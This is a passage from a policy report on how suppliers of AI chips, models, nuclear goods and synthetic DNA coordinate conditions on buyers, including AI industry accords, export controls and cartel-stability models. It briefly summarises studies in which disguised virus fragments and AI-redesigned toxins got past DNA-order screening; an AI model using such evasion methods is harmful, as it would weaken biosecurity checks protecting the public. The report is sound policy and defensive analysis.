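In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models that an attacker could exploit, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate AI systems, and model abilities that could cause serious harm. The agreement doesn't oblige members to refuse a customer. If one member reported a new kind of attack, several others might tighten their terms of use in the same week, but these would be matching conditions rather than joint ones unless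 the members had agreed to make the change.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also held their own safety talks. In mid-September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the talks had been going on for several weeks, NDTV Profit reported. He compared them with the way airlines help one another on safety, and said the companies didn't need an antitrust waiver for them.

The talks became public a few days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. An agreement on such restraint would restrict the companies' own work. All three also sell access to models, so they could set a joint condition for customers. Lehane announced neither, and the talks don't seem to bind anyone so far.

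### The White House accord

Two weeks later, on 29 September, the three companies signed a wider agreement with President Trump. The leaders of Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
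- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies promised to apply these safety measures to their own models. The accord doesn't require them to ask anything of their customers, although the outside audit resembles the one in the ten-supplier example.

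Nvidia sells chips to the other signatories and to many developers that did not sign. The accord currently lets it sell to a developer that has no outside auditor. Nvidia could instead refuse large orders from any developer without the four layers, which would extend the accord's requirements to its large customers. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud suppliers, did not sign the accord.

The accord is also a weak promise about the companies' own conduct. It has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). A company could hire a lenient auditor and still comply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would police themselves. In a remark quoted by Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation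 pledge* (2026), Elon Musk of xAI described it as "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than companies grading only their own.

Two parts of the plan could strengthen it. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which auditors could eventually use to decide what to look for. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord also allows for the possibility that governments will later make its measures law.

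### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing puts conditions on customers. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public and instead offered access to launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

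Under the launch terms, these organisations were to use the model for defence, such as finding flaws in their own products before attackers did. Anthropic asked the partners to share what they learned with the rest of the industry and offered up to $100 million in free use. The partners used the model without receiving its weights, so Anthropic could cut off any partner that broke the terms.

Anthropic alone set the restriction on access in Glasswing and chose who could join. Google, Microsoft and the others joined as users of the model. Glasswing can look like a supplier group because so many large technology companies joined, and it has drawn antitrust criticism. But joining did not require Google to hold back a similar model of its own, so anyone Anthropic turned away could wait for another developer to catch up, or for an open-weight model with the same abilities.

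### Does any group set common safety conditions?

None of these arrangements meets all three requirements of a full supplier group: members control who joins, set common safety conditions for buyers, and have some way to deal with a member that ignores those conditions.

| Arrangement | Who decides on membership? | What must members do? | Common condition on buyers? | If a member breaks ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
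| 2023 understanding | The three governments | Restrict advanced lithography exports to China; avoid backfilling | Yes, based on ownership and type of chip | No published penalty |
| Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | Unclear, but the United States leads | Cooperate in general terms | No | No penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Share safety information | No | No published penalty |
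| Three-company talks | The three companies | Nothing announced | No | No penalty |
| White House accord | No rule for joining | Control and audit their own models | No | No penalty |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Use the model for defence and share lessons | Yes, but from a single supplier | Anthropic can withdraw access |

The 2023 understanding comes closest to a set of joint safety conditions. It is closed in practice, affects buyers and limits undercutting, but it lacks a penalty and the kind of safety aim an audit would serve.

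One way to tell whether a supplier group's conditions serve safety or national rivalry is to ask whether a careful buyer in a rival country could qualify and whether a careless buyer in a friendly country could fail. Neither could happen under the 2023 understanding. SMIC's advanced production lines would get no machines even if the company guarded its factories perfectly and let inspectors in every week. A reckless AI developer in California would be unaffected, because the rules apply to chip factories in China.

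The American government gave security reasons for its 2022 rules, linking advanced chips to China's nuclear weapons and missile programmes. CSIS notes that many countries' export laws apply only where there is such a link. Preventing a rival from building better missiles may well make other countries safer, but the rules leave the buyer no way to change the decision other than giving up advanced chips.

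The purpose of Pax Silica is less clear. When it began, the State Department said it was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. The Standard describes its aim as reducing dependence on China. Some members avoid choosing a side, and Kazakhstan also belongs to China's rival AI organisation. The purpose makes little difference to buyers for now, because Pax Silica hasn't set any conditions for them.

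The company agreements are more clearly about safety, but they mostly cover what members tell each other or how they manage their own models, so the arrangements with safety terms mostly place no requirements on buyers. The main arrangement that does restrict buyers isn't about how safely they use AI.

### A joint regime for chipmaking machines

A proposal published in Just Security would make the 2023 understanding a permanent regime. The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would agree on one list of controlled chipmaking machines and apply the same licensing rules to them. They could later extend the regime to the rest of the chip supply chain.

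The six would need a new body because the Wassenaar Arrangement no longer works well for this purpose. Set up in 1996, it coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. All 42 members must agree before its list changes, and Russia, a member, has blocked updates since 2022. Even when members agree on the list, each decides for itself whether to grant a licence. A smaller group could update its list faster and would leave fewer gaps between members' rules.

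Companies that lose sales to restrictions might also welcome common rules. If American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers all face the same restrictions, none loses a customer to another because its own government is stricter.

The proposal includes rewards and penalties. The United States could offer better trade terms to governments that align their rules, as it has done with Taiwan, which agreed in a trade deal to add American-style controls to its export law. A bill called the STRIDE Act would require the State Department to coordinate controls with allies. Another, the MATCH Act, would give allies 240 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. After that, the Commerce Department would apply American law directly to machines made in countries that had not matched them. The Dutch cabinet opposes this as an infringement of Dutch sovereignty.

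This would solve the main weakness of the 2023 understanding, because a slow or reluctant member would face a deadline and a penalty for missing it. But one powerful member would impose that penalty under its own law. The regime would also keep its old purpose, since its supporters want to limit China's access to technology. A chipmaker could not qualify for machines by showing that its customers use AI safely.

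### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use the same control over supply for a different purpose. It borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A new International AI Agency would set safeguards for advanced AI and check whether countries follow them. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to countries that passed.

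To pass, a country would have to regulate its own AI developers. Belfield's model rules begin with a duty to notify the government before a very large training run. Over time, regulators could add risk assessments before training, stronger protection against theft, audits of data centres and independent tests before release. A country that failed could improve its rules and apply again.

Under the agreement, national regulators would examine whether developers test their models properly, and the agency would check the regulators. The supplier countries would only need to look up whether the buyer's country had passed the agency's check, so ASML and TSMC would not have to judge a developer's testing, which they can't do.

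Belfield sets out four phases:

1. Give every advanced AI chip a unique identity and record its owner in a register. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and check it with random audits. If a chip disappears, the last recorded holder answers for it.
3. Build security features into new chips, such as location checks or a way to switch off a stolen chip.
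4. Withhold the newest chips from countries that don't take part in the agency's scheme.

Most of this would also help enforce today's export controls, so governments could begin without deciding whether to take the last step. The register would provide some of the missing information that makes chip smuggling so hard to measure.

Few governments would need to participate actively, because Belfield finds the key companies only in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The agreement would also cover few goods, since the most advanced AI chips are less than 1% of high-end chips. A refusal to sell would hurt buyers more over time, because new generations of chips replace old ones so quickly that stockpiling doesn't help for long.

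Belfield says less about what would happen if a member defected, and relies on self-interest to prevent it. A government that has imposed costly rules on its own developers would not want a "compute haven" abroad to attract business by having none, so it should not want to supply one. This is plausible for a government with a large AI industry to protect, but less so for one that mainly sells equipment, which would earn money from the sale while developers in other countries faced the competition from the haven. For chipmaking machines, at least, the proposed regime could rely on American pressure to deter such sales.

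A second difficulty is that the agreement's test applies to countries, while the risks come from particular developers. A careless developer could buy as many of the newest chips as its regulator allowed if its country passed, while a careful one in a country that failed would not get a large supply.

The agreement does much better than the existing groups at basing access on safety rather than rivalry. China could in principle qualify by adopting the safeguards and letting the agency verify them, while a friendly country with no AI rules would fail. Belfield expects that large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent this. Washington would also find it hard to accept having to sell its best chips to a rival that qualified or refuse them to a partner that did not.

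## What happened when suppliers in other fields did this?

Belfield's plan for AI chips borrows from nuclear trade, where governments have coordinated their conditions of supply since the 1970s. Companies that make DNA to order and companies that build nuclear power plants have also written joint conditions.

| Group | Members | Main condition on buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | 48 governments | A country without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all its nuclear activities |
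| International Gene Synthesis Consortium, 2009 | DNA makers with about 80% of the market, by their own estimate | Customers and their orders must pass a security check |
| Nuclear plant exporters' Principles of Conduct, 2011 | Most of the large reactor makers | The buyer's country should have rules on safety, liability and inspection |

### India's test and the London meetings

In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which used heavy water from the United States. The reactor had no international safeguards, which are the inspections, seals and cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a country is not turning civil nuclear material into weapons. This was partly because Canada agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed (Stewart, *Finally a functional regime*,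 2025).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required safeguards on exports of nuclear materials and equipment, but not know-how. It also didn't bind France, a major exporter that had refused to sign. The Zangger Committee, an earlier group of exporters, had listed the goods that needed safeguards. American officials worried that its members would ignore the list if they expected France to undercut them, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

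Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, chose a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear countries over a large public conference, probably because a small group would find it easier to agree. The seven countries were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. Together they had nearly all the relevant supply capacity, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017).

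France was the hardest to persuade. Its officials feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and they did not want the others to isolate them or push them into policies they disliked. But Japan and West Germany were unlikely to join without France, so in April 1975 Kissinger promised the French that the group would decide by consensus, leave signed contracts unaffected, and meet informally and confidentially. The group met in London that month. It still decides by consensus in private and exempts some old contracts.

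By November the seven suppliers had agreed on common guidelines. A buyer had to promise not to make nuclear explosives, protect the goods against theft and accept safeguards on whatever it imported. The suppliers promised "restraint" in selling technology for enrichment and reprocessing, the two ways to produce material for a bomb.

The nuclear suppliers' guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities. Without them, a country could buy an inspected reactor and run an uninspected one next to it. In September 1975 Britain believed that four of the seven governments supported full-scope safeguards, and that two more would accept them if France did. France refused, because the condition would have imposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's obligations on countries that, like France, had not signed it. One government could therefore keep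 the common condition weaker than the other six would have accepted.

The group grew to 15 governments by 1977. Its members discussed inviting customers, possibly including India and Pakistan, but never decided whether to do so. They passed over Australia because inviting one uranium producer would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon too. After September 1977, the group did not meet again for more than 13 years. France argued that another meeting would anger developing countries, and the new American administration preferred to deal with reprocessing elsewhere.

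### The years without meetings

Pakistan's weapons programme revealed a gap in the guidelines. The United States had worried most about a reprocessing plant that France was due to supply, and in 1977 France told Pakistan that it would not deliver the plant. By then Pakistan was working on enrichment instead, using centrifuge designs taken from URENCO, a European enrichment company.

Pakistan bought many of the parts as ordinary industrial goods. One example was the inverter, an electrical device used in lifts and other machinery. Some high-frequency inverters can also drive centrifuges. British officials suspected as early as 1976 that Pakistan was looking for inverters, but the group's list did not cover dual-use goods. Britain moved to control its own exports in 1978 and then approached other governments separately, starting with five countries that it believed made inverters and then six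 that might. It did not approach several other countries that could have made them, including the Soviet Union, China and Spain.

Stewart found that some governments agreed to controls, but slowly and with very uneven coverage. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Regular meetings might not have stopped Pakistan, since it already had the designs and the members had never seriously discussed a dual-use list. But the meetings would at least have given Britain one place to raise the problem with all the main suppliers.

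### Full inspection and the no-undercut rule

The group met again in March 1991, after the Gulf War had exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Although Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had used dual-use imports to make equipment that nobody would have sold it openly. France was preparing to join the treaty, so it dropped its objection to full-scope safeguards.

At a 1992 meeting in Warsaw, the members made those safeguards a condition of all significant new nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons. They also adopted a list of dual-use goods and a no-undercut rule for them. A government that refuses to license a dual-use export notifies the other members. Members now share these notices through a secure online system, as Reitmann explains in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Any other member that receives an application for the same sale must consult the government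 that refused before approving it.

This is the milder kind of no-undercut rule. In its description of itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group stresses that members never vote on a licence together. Each government decides under its own law. The guidelines are not legally binding, the group has no secretariat, and nobody verifies that members follow the rules.

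The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. A government that wants to join should be able to supply listed goods (or have them pass through its territory), enforce export controls and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a similar agreement. These are only "factors" for members to consider, and all 48 must consent, so a government can meet every one and still be refused. That makes it a closed group in this report's terms. But it is less of a sellers' club than it was in 1975, since most members also import nuclear goods and have to give the same assurances as other buyers.

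### "Fullest possible exchange"

Countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty expected access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

Many developing countries argue that the suppliers broke this bargain by adding their own conditions. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mainly developing countries, calls limits on peaceful nuclear trade discriminatory and wants all countries to negotiate any controls together. Critics have called the suppliers' group a cartel that withholds technology (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, 2025). The United States replies that Article IV gives no unconditional right to a sale, because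 a supplier must also consider whether the sale would help spread nuclear weapons.

The group replies that it refuses very little. According to its 2026 description, few parties to the treaty have been refused a listed item, and almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Members also argue that predictable rules make suppliers more willing to sell.

The limited evidence mostly supports the members' claims about how much trade they block. The group does not collect or publish figures on refusals. The European Union does so for all dual-use goods, and its governments refused 813 licences in 2022, worth about 0.04% of EU exports. Reitmann adds that only 2% of EU exports fall under export controls, so refusals came to roughly a fiftieth of the controlled trade. These figures leave out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal. Maletta and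 colleagues also cite several studies finding that the success or failure of civil nuclear power programmes depends mainly on domestic politics and economics. Other studies find that countries with export controls trade more in advanced goods, but a country may well adopt controls because its trade is growing.

None of this answers the complaint that buyers had no say in the rules. In its description, the group acknowledges that outsiders took no part in making the guidelines and that this has caused concern. It responds by explaining its members' good intentions, but that does not give outsiders a vote.

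The Nuclear Suppliers Group has changed more on secrecy. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Pages 20-23 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (1976) records that at a meeting in June 1976, Sweden wanted to announce the group's existence to avoid making buyers suspicious, while others preferred confidentiality. Press leaks strengthened Sweden's case. The members had the IAEA publish the guidelines in February 1978, partly to answer talk of a "secret cartel".

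The conferences that review the treaty also put pressure on the group. In 1995 the parties called for more transparency in nuclear export controls, and in 2000 they asked that any supplier arrangement be transparent and not hamper peaceful nuclear energy, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The group set up a working group on openness in 1996, held public seminars in 1997 and 1999, and opened a website in 2002. It now explains each change to its lists and briefs governments outside the group. Its meetings remain confidential, and members have not agreed to tell even the IAEA which exports they have refused.

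Governments outside the group can also declare that they will follow its guidelines. Six have done so, including India and Pakistan. The declaration gives them no rights in the group, although members may count it in their favour if they apply to join.

The dispute has recently moved to the United Nations General Assembly. China, a member of the group, has sponsored three resolutions there criticising "undue" restrictions on peaceful technology. They passed with 78 votes in 2021, 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, with 53 votes against each time. Russia, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Belarus, also members, voted for all three. Brazil abstained in 2022 but voted in favour in 2024.

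The votes are a poor measure of anger about nuclear trade, because the resolutions also cover chemical and biological technology, and several governments and commentators believe China's real target is American controls on semiconductors. If they are right, the dispute that began over nuclear reactors already includes AI chips.

### The exception for India

The 1992 rule barred members from selling reactors or fuel to India, because India had nuclear weapons, had not signed the treaty and kept part of its programme closed to inspectors. In 2008 the United States proposed exempting India, and the members agreed. They may now sell to Indian civil sites under IAEA safeguards.

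In return, India separated its civil sites from its military ones, opened the civil sites to IAEA inspectors, promised to follow the group's guidelines and continued its moratorium on nuclear tests. Supporters could say that this put more of India's programme under inspection than refusing to supply India had. Critics answer that India got the main commercial benefit of the treaty without giving up its weapons, and that nuclear material still passes between its civil and military sites.

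The exception for India also weakened the group's claim to apply one rule to everyone. Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, has long complained that India gets special treatment. The members had some reason to treat the two countries differently, because the network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had passed enrichment technology to North Korea, Iran and Libya. But they changed the rule for one named country without publishing criteria that other countries could meet.

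The same problem has blocked India's membership ever since. Some members think India would strengthen the group. Others reply that India already follows the guidelines, that a 49th member would make consensus harder, and that the group should not admit a nuclear-armed country that has rejected the treaty. The order of admission also matters, because India could veto Pakistan if it joined first.

The members have spent years discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting countries outside the treaty. Batool's *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access* calls for clear admission rules for these countries and fair access to nuclear energy for developing countries vulnerable to climate change.

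### Members who filled the gap

India and Pakistan found sellers inside the group without waiting for an exception. The 1992 rule allowed exports essential to the safety of an existing reactor and exports under agreements made before the rule. Russia used the safety clause to justify sending fuel to India's Tarapur reactors in 2001. China joined the group in 2004 and said that its older agreements with Pakistan covered two reactors at Chashma. In 2010 it announced two more and said that the agreements covered those too.

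Other members objected that reactor safety was probably not at risk in India and that the document China relied on was not a supply agreement. But the group could not overrule either government, because a collective decision needed the consent of the member it criticised. The joint condition had some effect, since the refused buyers still had to accept safeguards on the particular reactors, but it did not get either country to open its whole programme.

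### Why stricter inspections never became universal

Full-scope safeguards have a serious weakness, because inspectors mainly check what a country has declared. After the discoveries in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency approved the model text in 1997. By the end of 2024, 182 countries had full-scope safeguards, and 142 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force.

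The Nuclear Suppliers Group could have made the Additional Protocol a condition for all listed nuclear exports. It encouraged countries to adopt the protocol in 2000 and discussed requiring it in 2005 and 2006. Fifteen years later, most members supported the requirement but the group still had no consensus, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2021).

Some of the resistance came from members that would not have met the condition themselves. Argentina and Brazil had reactors but had not signed the protocol, and Belarus had signed it without bringing it into force. A strict rule would have cut all three off from the fuel and parts they needed. Brazil also objects in principle to asking more of countries without nuclear weapons while nuclear-armed countries do so little to disarm. China had a commercial reason to hesitate because it was selling reactors to Pakistan, which had no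 protocol either.

In 2011 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group reached a compromise on enrichment and reprocessing technology. A buyer needs an Additional Protocol or, until it has one, a regional inspection system that the IAEA has approved. Argentina and Brazil inspect each other under such a system, so they qualify. The Center on Global Energy Policy suggests extending similar wording to all listed nuclear goods, or exempting existing contracts. Exempting existing contracts would probably attract more votes, but China used an earlier exemption of this kind to supply Pakistan.

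Consensus also protects existing rules, because all 48 members must agree to weaken them, just as they must to strengthen them. The Carnegie Endowment expects this to deter attempts to weaken the guidelines, at least in the short term, if suppliers start to put commercial interests first.

It is hard to say how many weapons programmes the group has prevented. The best evidence of its influence is that others copied it. By 2015, 79 UN member states had adopted nuclear control lists. Reitmann reports that members share less information as relations between them worsen. This threatens the group's practical work, because the no-undercut rule can't work if a government never hears about the first refusal.

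### DNA made to order

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA from a sequence the customer sends them. Most orders are for ordinary research, but a customer could also order parts of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian journalist bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London home.

Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Members agreed to compare each gene order with a shared database of regulated pathogens and to check who the customer was. They also agreed to refuse suspicious orders, report them to the authorities and keep records for eight years. The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity.

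The International Association Synthetic Biology, a mainly German trade group, published a rival to the consortium's code in the same year. The group wanted a human expert to look at every suspicious match, while DNA2.0 and GENEART had proposed a faster, more automatic comparison with a fixed list. The consortium's final protocol included human review, so in this case competition between codes did not produce the weaker standard.

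The consortium's members do not publish the orders they refuse, so outsiders can't tell how many dangerous customers they have turned away or where those customers went. A refused customer could try a supplier outside the consortium. These suppliers make up about a fifth of the market, and those that skip the checks save money. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA.

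In the best-known test of the system, reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The companies broke no law, because American rules cover the complete set of the virus's genes and not each separate piece. But someone with the right skills could have joined the pieces. The test shows that a buyer could get past the checks, but not how often a less skilled buyer would be caught.

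The checks also have to be updated as AI improves. In 2025, Wittmann and colleagues showed in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They then worked with screening providers to update the software, which afterwards caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

Governments have supported screening, but at the end of 2025 neither the United States nor the European Union required every DNA company to do it. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, which would have put pressure on non-members through their customers. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed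 mandatory screening in December 2025.

### The reactor makers' principles

Companies that build nuclear power plants published Principles of Conduct in September 2011, after about three years of talks organised by a Washington think tank. The Principles cover safety, physical security, the environment, compensation for accidents, the spread of nuclear weapons, and business ethics. Adopters included the main reactor makers of France, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the United States. Russia's state exporter took part in the drafting, but the Chinese companies were not among the first to adopt the Principles.

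Before signing a contract, a company selling a nuclear plant is supposed to judge whether the buyer's country is ready for one. It looks for a working safety regulator, a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and a law on who pays after an accident. Each company makes this judgement alone. The companies have no shared list of refused buyers, no rule against making a sale that another company has refused, and no penalty for selling to a country that isn't ready.

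No widely known sale has failed because of the Principles. Unsuitable buyers may have improved their laws before asking to buy, or the companies may never have applied the test strictly. Public evidence isn't enough to tell which, because governments already required much of what the Principles cover. For example, most reactor makers could not sell to Pakistan anyway under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, and China, whose companies had not adopted the Principles, was already supplying it.

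Researchers can test the DNA companies' protocol more easily than they can test whether reactor sellers are careful, because they can order DNA and see whether it arrives, but they can't order a reactor as a test.

### Where AI differs

A joint condition on AI would have to change much faster than the nuclear rules have. The Nuclear Suppliers Group makes small changes to its lists every year, but its last full review took from 2010 to 2013 and produced 54 amendments. Chip designers release new products about once a year, so an AI review that took as long would produce an outdated list. Fast progress also helps suppliers, because stockpiled chips soon fall behind, whereas a reactor bought today can run for decades.

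Copying makes model weights harder to control than uranium. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and count uranium, and a country that gives some away has less left, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Chips are physical goods like uranium, so chip suppliers can learn more from the nuclear case than model suppliers can. DNA companies are in between, because the sequences of many dangerous viruses are public but a customer still needs a person or machine to make the physical DNA.

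The nuclear conditions also rest on promises that the buyers made. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which those without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspectors. No comparable treaty covers AI. A country refused chips could not claim a treaty right to the technology, as nuclear buyers can under Article IV, but it would have a stronger complaint that the suppliers were enforcing rules it had never accepted. The treaty's review conferences also gave critics a regular place to demand openness. An AI supplier group would face no such meeting unless it created one.

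Finally, suppliers have no agreed way to inspect an AI developer. Since 1992, a government deciding on a reactor sale has been able to look up whether the buyer's country has a full-scope safeguards agreement, and every member relies on the IAEA to do the inspecting. The three cloud companies in the ten-supplier example could copy the no-undercut rule for dual-use goods fairly easily, since it needs only a shared list of refusals and a duty to consult, though competition law may limit even that. But they have no equivalent of the IAEA to carry out their audit. If one company accepted an auditor that another thought too lenient, they would have no common standard to settle the disagreement.

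## Why do supplier groups stay small?

The nuclear suppliers started with seven governments. The 2023 understanding on chipmaking machines has three, and the safety talks among AI developers involve three companies. There are four possible explanations for groups of this size, and each points to a different remedy:

- Few suppliers exist. The group may already include everyone it needs.
- Other suppliers gain more by staying out. They need a reward for joining or a penalty for refusing.
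- Members keep others out. Growth then depends on the admission rules.
- More members would weaken the rules. In that case it may be better to stay small.

### Nobody left to invite

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, so a group of those three would have few other suppliers to add. The seven governments that met in London in 1975 had nearly all the relevant nuclear capacity. In both cases, the group's share of supply matters more than its number of members.

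The 2023 understanding was close to complete for lithography machines, but not for chipmaking as a whole. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) names Germany, South Korea and Taiwan alongside the Netherlands and Japan as countries that control key steps. It quotes Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, as saying in December 2024 that she had to make sure China couldn't simply buy restricted goods from Japan, Korea or Europe.

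A scarcity of suppliers also can't explain why only three of the ten cloud suppliers in the earlier example require an audit, since the other seven could join them.

### When staying out pays more

Economists first studied this problem in price-fixing cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel and cut output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same higher price without cutting their own output, so they always earn more than the members. George Stigler had noticed something similar about mergers in 1950, writing that each firm gives the organiser "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

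A group is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that a finite industry always has at least one cartel size that is stable in both ways, because a firm that leaves also lowers the price it will get as an outsider. In their numerical example, three firms is the only stable cartel size in any industry with four or more firms.

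Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied similar reasoning to treaties that no outside authority can enforce. Such a treaty lasts only if each member country prefers staying in to leaving. Joint safety conditions face the same difficulty. If three of ten cloud suppliers turn away reckless customers, all ten benefit from fewer accidents and less public alarm about their industry, but only those three lose the sales.

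Suppose imposing the audit costs a supplier 10 in staff time and lost customers, and gives each of the ten suppliers, itself included, a benefit of 4. No supplier would impose it alone, because it would lose 10 and gain only 4. If a group of *k* suppliers imposes it, each member gets 4*k* − 10 and each non-member gets 4*k*. The members decide together and drop the audit if it leaves them worse off than having none.

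| Members | Each member gets | Each non-member gets | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 8 | The members drop the audit, so everyone gets 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | Nobody wants to leave or join |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | Any member could leave and get 12 |
| 10 | 30 | – | Any member could leave and get 36 |

The stable group size is three. If one member left, the other two would drop the audit, and the gain of the one that left would fall from 2 to 0. A fourth supplier would gain 6 by joining, but it already gains 12 by staying out. With three members, the ten suppliers together gain 90, compared with 300 if all of them joined.

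Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, show that the stable group size in this kind of model is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up. Here that is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3.

Suppose refused customers move to suppliers abroad, outside the original ten, and the lost sales raise each member's cost to 18. Three members would lose 6 each and four would lose 2 each, so the group needs five. Those five would gain 2 each, while the other five suppliers would gain 20 each. The group grows only because a smaller one no longer covers its costs. At a cost of 39, it would need all ten suppliers, and each would gain just 1. Above 40, even a group of ten would abandon the conditions.

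In this model, a large group forms only when its members have little to gain. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, likewise found that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three to at least 200.

The version with a cost of 18 probably also overstates the group's gains. If reckless customers can get chips abroad, the audit both costs more and prevents fewer accidents. If the benefit fell from 4 to 2, the group would need nine members just to break even.

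Later research has also mostly found small groups. The review *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the founding papers found that only two or three countries typically join without extra incentives.

But that result depends on assumptions about cost. In the example above, a supplier either imposes the audit or doesn't. If members can also choose how strict to be, one departure usually makes the others only slightly less strict, so no member is indispensable. Karp and Simon prove that the stable group then has at most three members, provided that benefits grow in proportion to effort and the cost of each extra bit of effort rises at a steady or increasing rate. Without that condition on costs, the group can be any size. A larger group can be stable if adding the last member makes a much stricter standard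 worthwhile for everyone. Suppose a permanent team of inspectors were worth paying for only if seven cloud suppliers took part. Any supplier that left would lose the inspectors, so all seven would have a good reason to stay.

### Making it costly to stay out

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a club of countries that all set a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a ton, and penalize non-members by putting the same percentage tariff on all imports from them. Nordhaus estimates that a 2% tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion a year if it were the only non-member. A fairly low tariff would bring in most countries as long as the carbon price was no more than about $50 a ton.

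In the ten-supplier example, an outsider is better off joining if the penalty for staying out is above 6, however many members there already are. With *k* members and a penalty *p*, an outsider gets 4*k* − *p*. If it joins, it gets 4(*k* + 1) − 10, which equals 4*k* − 6. Once the three founders can impose a penalty above 6, a fourth supplier joins, then a fifth, and so on up to ten. If the audit costs 18 instead of 10, the penalty has to be above 14.

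Nordhaus chose tariffs partly because the countries that impose them gain from them. Most sanctions hurt both sides, as when Europe restricts trade with Russian energy companies and pays more for energy. If penalising each of the seven outsiders left each founder 1 worse off, each founder's gain of 2 would become a loss of 5. The founders would impose the penalties only if they expected the threat to work quickly.

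The three cloud suppliers also have little leverage over Amazon if it stays outside the group. They could ask Nvidia to serve audited suppliers first, but Nvidia would have to disadvantage one of its largest customers, and Amazon designs its own chips. A small supplier that depends on Nvidia would be much easier to pressure into joining. Competition law might forbid the threat in either case.

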